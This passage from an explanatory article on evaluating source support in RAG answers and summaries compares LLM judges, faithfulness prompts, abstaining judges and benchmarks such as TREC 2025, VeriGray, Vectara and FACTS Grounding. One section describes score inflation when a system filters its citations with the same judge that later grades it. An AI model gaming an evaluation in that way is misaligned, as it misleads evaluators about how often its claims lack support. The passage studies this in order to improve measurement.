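With the factual correctness prompt, the three best judges came fairly close to the agreement between two human annotators (0.81). With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 had the lowest kappa of the seven judges. It flagged 381 of the 499 answers that the annotator considered free of hallucinations, while Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 84.

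To check whether the wording or length of the prompts could explain the difference, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a more structured faithfulness prompt and a shorter factual correctness prompt for GPT-5-mini. Neither change had a detectable effect, so the criterion itself was responsible for the difference. When they removed the extra details from answers judged with the faithfulness prompt, the share of correct answers that the judge flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Most of these false alarms were therefore about true details that the reference didn't contain, like the cerulean sky.

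The annotator labelled factual correctness, so a judge that correctly applies a faithfulness prompt should disagree with those labels whenever an answer adds a true detail that isn't in the source. The results therefore don't show that GPT-5.4 is a poor judge of support. It may have followed the instruction strictly, while Claude Opus 4.7 may have also relied on its own knowledge of the facts. Evaluators of RAG usually want faithfulness, so GPT-5.4's behaviour could be better for that purpose. The experiment can't settle this because nobody labelled the answers for faithfulness, but it does show that two leading models can interpret the same instruction very differently.

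A judge can apply a rule correctly in simple cases and still fail on real answers. All seven judges passed a short test of simple cases for the factual correctness prompt, but Llama 3 8B missed 260 of 401 hallucinations in the real answers with that prompt.

The references in this experiment were also very short. Comparing an answer with one or two words is easier than finding a qualification in five long passages, so we can't infer from the kappa of 0.72 how well the same model would judge RAG answers.

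### When a judge scores its own selections

A RAG system can improve its answers by using a judge to check its citations and dropping the ones that fail. But if the evaluator then scores the system with the same judge, the score mostly measures how consistent the judge's verdicts are.

Suppose that 80 of a system's 100 sentences are supported, and that its filter is as lenient as GPT-4o mini was in English with the basic prompt. The filter keeps about 75 of the supported sentences and 15 of the unsupported ones, so the true share of supported sentences rises from 80% to 83%. If the same judge then scores the filtered output, it will accept all 90 sentences, including the 15 unsupported ones it missed the first time, and give the system a score of 100%.

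In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) report signs of this from TREC 2025. In a track that used an automatic judge, filtering citations raised their system's citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and all their filtered versions scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In the RAG track, where people judged the citations, their methods had weighted precision scores of 0.59, 0.69 and 0.80. The automatic scores suggested that the methods were nearly perfect and almost equally good, while the human assessors found large differences and plenty of room for improvement.

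The comparison shows that a score of 0.99 from a judge involved in writing the answer carries little information. We can't measure the inflation by subtracting one score from the other, because the two tracks had different tasks and metrics. The spread in the human scores also suggests that some of the methods really were better than others.

Circularity can arise unintentionally when a developer trains a system with one model as the judge and an evaluator later chooses the same model or a similar one. Choosing a different model helps only if it makes different mistakes, and the agreement between GPT-4o and Llama on the disputed TREC pairs suggests that models share many mistakes. Circularity can also undermine earlier evidence that a judge ranks systems well. Dietz and colleagues cite a test of a judge that rates the relevance of search results. The tau between its ranking of systems and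 the human ranking was 0.89 for ordinary systems but 0.63 once systems included the judge's own ratings. GPT-4o's high tau at TREC 2024 might fall in the same way if many systems began to use GPT-4o to filter their sentences.

Dietz and colleagues recommend blind evaluation, in which developers can't see the prompts and reference material that the evaluator will use. An evaluator can also have people label a fresh sample of each system's final answers, which is the only direct way to count the errors that the filter missed.

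### Judges that may abstain

A judge can abstain when it is unsure and leave the claim to a person. If GPT-4o's partial verdicts in the TREC data had counted as abstentions, people would have had to judge 36% of the sentences. GPT-4o's agreement with the assessors would have risen from 56% on all sentences to only 69% on those it decided. Reports of such a judge's accuracy also need to include how often it abstained, since a judge can look very accurate by deciding only the easiest cases.

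Jenkins and Cardei built a judge that returns "support", "refute" or "abstain" along with the passages for each side. An entailment model scores how strongly each passage supports the claim and how strongly it contradicts it. Passages with support scores above one threshold form the supporting set, and passages with contradiction scores above another form the refuting set. If both sets are empty, the judge abstains. If only one set contains passages, the judge returns the verdict for that side. If both do, the judge compares the strongest passage on each side and can abstain when the difference is smaller than a chosen margin.

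The thresholds come from conformal prediction, the technique that other researchers use to filter out doubtful claims. For each claim in a set of labelled examples, Jenkins and Cardei find the truly supporting passage to which the entailment model gives the highest score. They then set the threshold low enough to include that passage for, say, 90% of the examples. If $E^+$ is the set of passages that really support a new claim, $\hat{E}^+$ is the set that the judge returns, and $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate, then

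$$P\left(\hat{E}^+ \cap E^+ \neq \emptyset\right) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

When $\alpha$ is 0.1, the judge will show at least one real supporting passage at least 90% of the time, if the search found one. The same holds for refuting passages. This helps a person reviewing the claim, because the judge is unlikely to have left out all the relevant evidence.

The guarantee covers only the evidence, so a weak entailment model can meet it by returning more passages, including irrelevant ones, and still give the wrong verdict. The main test provides almost no information about verdict accuracy, because 803 of the 804 claims with a single correct verdict were supported. A judge that always answered "support" would have scored 99.9% on those claims.

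The guarantee also assumes that new claims resemble the labelled examples. On a different dataset, FEVER, the share of claims for which the judge returned real evidence fell short of the target by up to 12.7 percentage points. If the search misses all the relevant passages, the judge can still give a confident verdict based on a single irrelevant passage with a high score.

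## How often are the claims of current systems supported?

Published rates for the same model can differ by a factor of five. In one test, people found that 6% of the sentences in summaries by GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, were unfaithful to the article. In another, an automatic judge flagged more than 10% of GPT-5's summaries, and in a third, two automatic judges failed 30% of its answers. In a fourth, people gave a system apparently built on GPT-5 a support score of 0.41 out of 1. The tests used different tasks and scoring rules, so these figures don't contradict each other.

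### Cited sentences at TREC 2025

The test closest to ordinary RAG is the TREC 2025 track, which Upadhyay and colleagues describe in their overview of March 2026. Teams had to answer long, multi-part questions in at most 400 words, citing passages from a large collection of web pages. Some teams searched for passages themselves, and others used passages the organisers supplied. NIST assessors checked the answers to 17 questions. As in 2024, they read only the first passage each sentence cited, and gave half credit for partial support and none for uncited sentences.

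By this measure (weighted recall), the best submission scored 0.84. Only seven scored above 0.7, and about half scored below 0.4. A score of 0.4 could come from an answer with 40% of its sentences fully supported and the rest unsupported, or from one with 80% partly supported and none fully supported, so it doesn't necessarily mean that 60% of the sentences lacked support.

Missing citations account for some of the low scores. The overview includes a sample answer about sport and society, written by the model Qwen3 32B. By a simple count, four of its 13 sentences have no citation. Even if the cited passages fully supported the other nine, the answer's recall would be only 0.69.

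The submissions with the best support tended to cover less of the question. The organisers divided each question into topics, such as athletes' pay or the business side of sport. People then checked how many of these topics each answer covered, for 20 submissions and 22 questions.

| Submission | Support score | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 16% |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.79 | 40% |
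| auto_plan | 0.45 | 62% |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 65% |
| Kun-Third | 0.36 | 70% |

Four of the 20 submissions had a support score above 0.5, and none of those four covered more than 40% of the topics. Among the submissions that covered at least half of the topics, the highest support score was 0.48. Submissions with broader coverage may have scored lower because a sentence covering several topics often draws on several passages, and the assessors read only one of them. It is also easier to stay close to the sources when saying little. But low coverage doesn't guarantee good support. One submission covered 24% of the topics and had a support score of only 0.11 according to the automatic judge.

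That judge, the open model GPT-OSS 120B, gave higher scores than the assessors did. The middle submission scored 0.55 with the automatic judge and about 0.4 with the assessors, while the system apparently built on GPT-5 scored 0.68 and 0.41. Anyone quoting a TREC score therefore has to state which judge it came from.

### Summaries checked sentence by sentence

VeriGray, Ding and colleagues' October 2025 benchmark, tests an easier task, in which the model summarises one document it is given, without having to search for sources or cite them. The prompt included an instruction to stick to the passage. Two graduate students then labelled every sentence in the summaries.

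Across all the models, 74% of sentences were faithful and 15% were unfaithful (contradicted or fabricated). About 9% were labelled Out-Dependent, meaning they need outside knowledge to be supported.

The unfaithful share differed widely between models. It was 6% for GPT-5 and 32% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest share, 3%, but it dates from 2024 and is now only of historical interest.

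Of GPT-5's sentences, 6% were unfaithful and another 16% were either Out-Dependent or ambiguous. Ding and colleagues don't report the last two categories separately for GPT-5, but ambiguous sentences were so rare overall that nearly all of the 16% must be Out-Dependent. GPT-5's failure rate is therefore 6% if sentences that rely on outside knowledge count as supported, and about 22% if they don't.

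The rate also depends on whether sentences or whole summaries are judged. VeriGray summaries average about five sentences, and the table shows the estimated share of five-sentence summaries that would contain at least one failure if sentences failed independently.

| Rule for Out-Dependent sentences | GPT-5 sentences that fail | Five-sentence summaries with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Count as supported | 6% | 27% |
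| Count as unsupported | about 22% | about 71% |

So GPT-5's failure rate could be 6% or 71% for the same sentences. The second column of percentages is only an estimate, but Ding and colleagues provide some evidence for the assumption behind it. They found little sign that an unfaithful sentence made any of the next four sentences more likely to be unfaithful.

Which of these rates to use depends on whether the reader welcomes additions from outside the document. GPT-5's additions were true, as far as the annotators could tell.

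GPT-5 is more faithful than Qwen3-8B under either rule, since its rate is at most 22% and Qwen3-8B's is at least 32%. The choice of rule matters more when two models fabricate at similar rates but differ in how much they add from memory.

### Two leaderboards with automatic judges

Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, has ranked models by hallucination rate since 2023. By 2025 the top models scored too similarly for the ranking to separate them well, so Vectara replaced the test that November. The new version has more than 7,700 articles, up from 1,000, and some are as long as 32,000 tokens. They cover subjects such as law, medicine and finance, and about half are complex texts, such as a reference manual for an electronic device.

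Each model has to summarise every article without inferring anything or using its own knowledge. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Each summary gets one verdict as a whole, with no category for partial support.

At the launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much more capable model, had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for complex articles than for simple ones and generally rose with article length.

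These rates leave out articles that a model declined to summarise. Vectara therefore publishes the share of articles each model answered, and its main chart listed only models that answered at least 95%. Refusals can still matter when hallucination rates are this low. If a model answers 95% of the articles and hallucinates in 5% of those summaries, its rate on the full set could be as high as 9.75%, nearly twice the published figure. This worst case assumes that it would have hallucinated in every summary it refused to write, but some refusals are probably justified.

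The prompt's ban on inference is also stricter than the usual definition of support, and the published rates don't show how often HHEM penalises valid inferences. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara's own researchers cite the limitations of current detection methods.

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark tests more than summarization. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its second version, which appeared in December 2025. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a user request, and an instruction to use only the document. For example, one user asks how robots that clean skyscraper windows work and what they mean for the people who do that job now.

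An answer passes only if the source, which includes the user's request, supports every claim that needs support. An answer also fails if it doesn't properly address the request. This stops a model from scoring well with vague replies, such as answering a question about the causes of the Great Depression by saying that it "was a difficult time in history with many causes and effects". Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 judge each answer separately, and the score is the average of the two pass rates.

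| Model | Answers that pass | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | ± 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | ± 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | ± 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | ± 3.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | ± 2.3 |

By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led this leaderboard with 76.17%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest.

Under this all-or-nothing rule, a pass rate of 74% would mean that only about 1.5% of claims were unsupported, if each answer made 20 independent claims. The share could be even lower, because some answers fail for not addressing the request.

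### Products that people already use

All of these tests use documents or questions that the organisers prepared. Audits of finished products are closer to what the public sees, but they rarely measure only support. The largest recent one is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

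The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

The 45% figure also counts answers that lacked context or presented opinion as fact, so it doesn't measure how many answers were unsupported. The sourcing figure is closer to that measure, but it includes answers that gave no source, so an assistant could improve its figure by adding the right links without changing its answers.

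In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight search products excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify each article, its publisher and its date, and to supply a link. Across 1,600 queries, more than 60% of the responses were incorrect. The test measured how well the products identified sources, but not how often their sources supported ordinary answers.

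The best-known figures for medicine and law describe systems from 2024, not current ones. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, found that the cited sources didn't support about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made when it could search the web. Nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. An automatic judge did most of the checking, and doctors verified a sample of its verdicts. If each statement had independently had a 30% chance of being unsupported, about two-thirds of answers with only three statements would have contained an unsupported one. The unsupported statements were therefore probably concentrated in some of the answers, unlike the unfaithful sentences in VeriGray.

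*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 questions, with the answers checked by hand. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases. An answer counted as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support its claim. This rule combines factual correctness and faithfulness, so an answer that accurately reports a mistaken source can count as a hallucination.

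### Which rates can be compared

The table shows how the four main tests differ, with GPT-5's result in each.

| Test | Task | Unit | Judge | Partly supported content | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2025 (March 2026) | Cited answers to long questions | Sentence and its first citation | NIST assessors | Half credit | Score of 0.41, for a system apparently built on it |
| VeriGray (October 2025) | Summaries of one document | Sentence | Two graduate students | Fails, unless outside knowledge fills the gap | 6% of sentences fail, or about 22% |
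| Vectara (November 2025) | Summaries of one article | Whole summary | HHEM | No separate verdict | More than 10% of summaries fail |
| FACTS Grounding (December 2025) | Long answers from one document | Whole answer | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 | Fails | 30.4% of answers fail |

These rates cannot be converted into one another. Converting a per-sentence rate into a per-answer rate requires knowing how many sentences each answer contains and how much the unsupported sentences are concentrated in the same answers, and most reports give neither. Even with that information, the documents and prompts would still differ. A system that scores 0.6 at TREC may therefore be more faithful than one that passes 70% of the prompts in FACTS Grounding.

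Rates from two versions of one test can be just as misleading. When the first FACTS Grounding leaderboard appeared in December 2024, the best model passed 83.6% of the prompts, according to Google DeepMind (2024). In March 2026, the best score on the same prompts was 76.17%. Google had changed the judges in between, so the lower score is not evidence that models had become less faithful.

The effect of that change can be estimated from the figures of Cheng and colleagues, who tested judges on 320 answers that people had also rated. The share of answers each judge accepted can be calculated from its reported precision and recall.

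| Who judged the 320 answers | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| People | 79% |
| Old judges: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96%, 85%, 77% (average 86%) |
| New judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 | 77%, 64% (average 70%) |

On average, the old judges set the pass rate about 7 points too high, and the new ones set it about 8 points too low. Changing the judges and prompt lowered the average pass rate by about 16 points without any change in the answers. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page, which collects published results, lists a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8%, apparently under the old judges, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% under the new ones. The stricter judging could explain all of that drop.

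Scores from the two years of the TREC track should also be compared with caution. In 2024 the assessors' labels gave an average of 0.53, with half credit for partial support, and in 2025 the median submission scored about 0.4. The 2025 questions were much longer, different teams took part, and the 2025 score counts uncited sentences, while the 2024 average covers only cited ones.

Readers can compare models within one version of one test if their scores differ by more than the margin of error. In FACTS Grounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored clearly higher than GPT-5, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly tied. TREC's support scores come from only 17 questions and have no published margins, so a gap of a few hundredths between two submissions is weak evidence of a real difference.

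Newer or more capable models are not always more faithful to their documents. This pattern appears in several tests, which makes it stronger evidence than any single rate. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score in the FACTS suite, which also tests search, images and knowledge from memory, but it passed fewer grounding prompts than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Vectara's test, its hallucination rate was about four times that of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.1 also did much worse than GPT-5 on grounding. Someone choosing a model released since these tests therefore can't assume that its support rate has improved.
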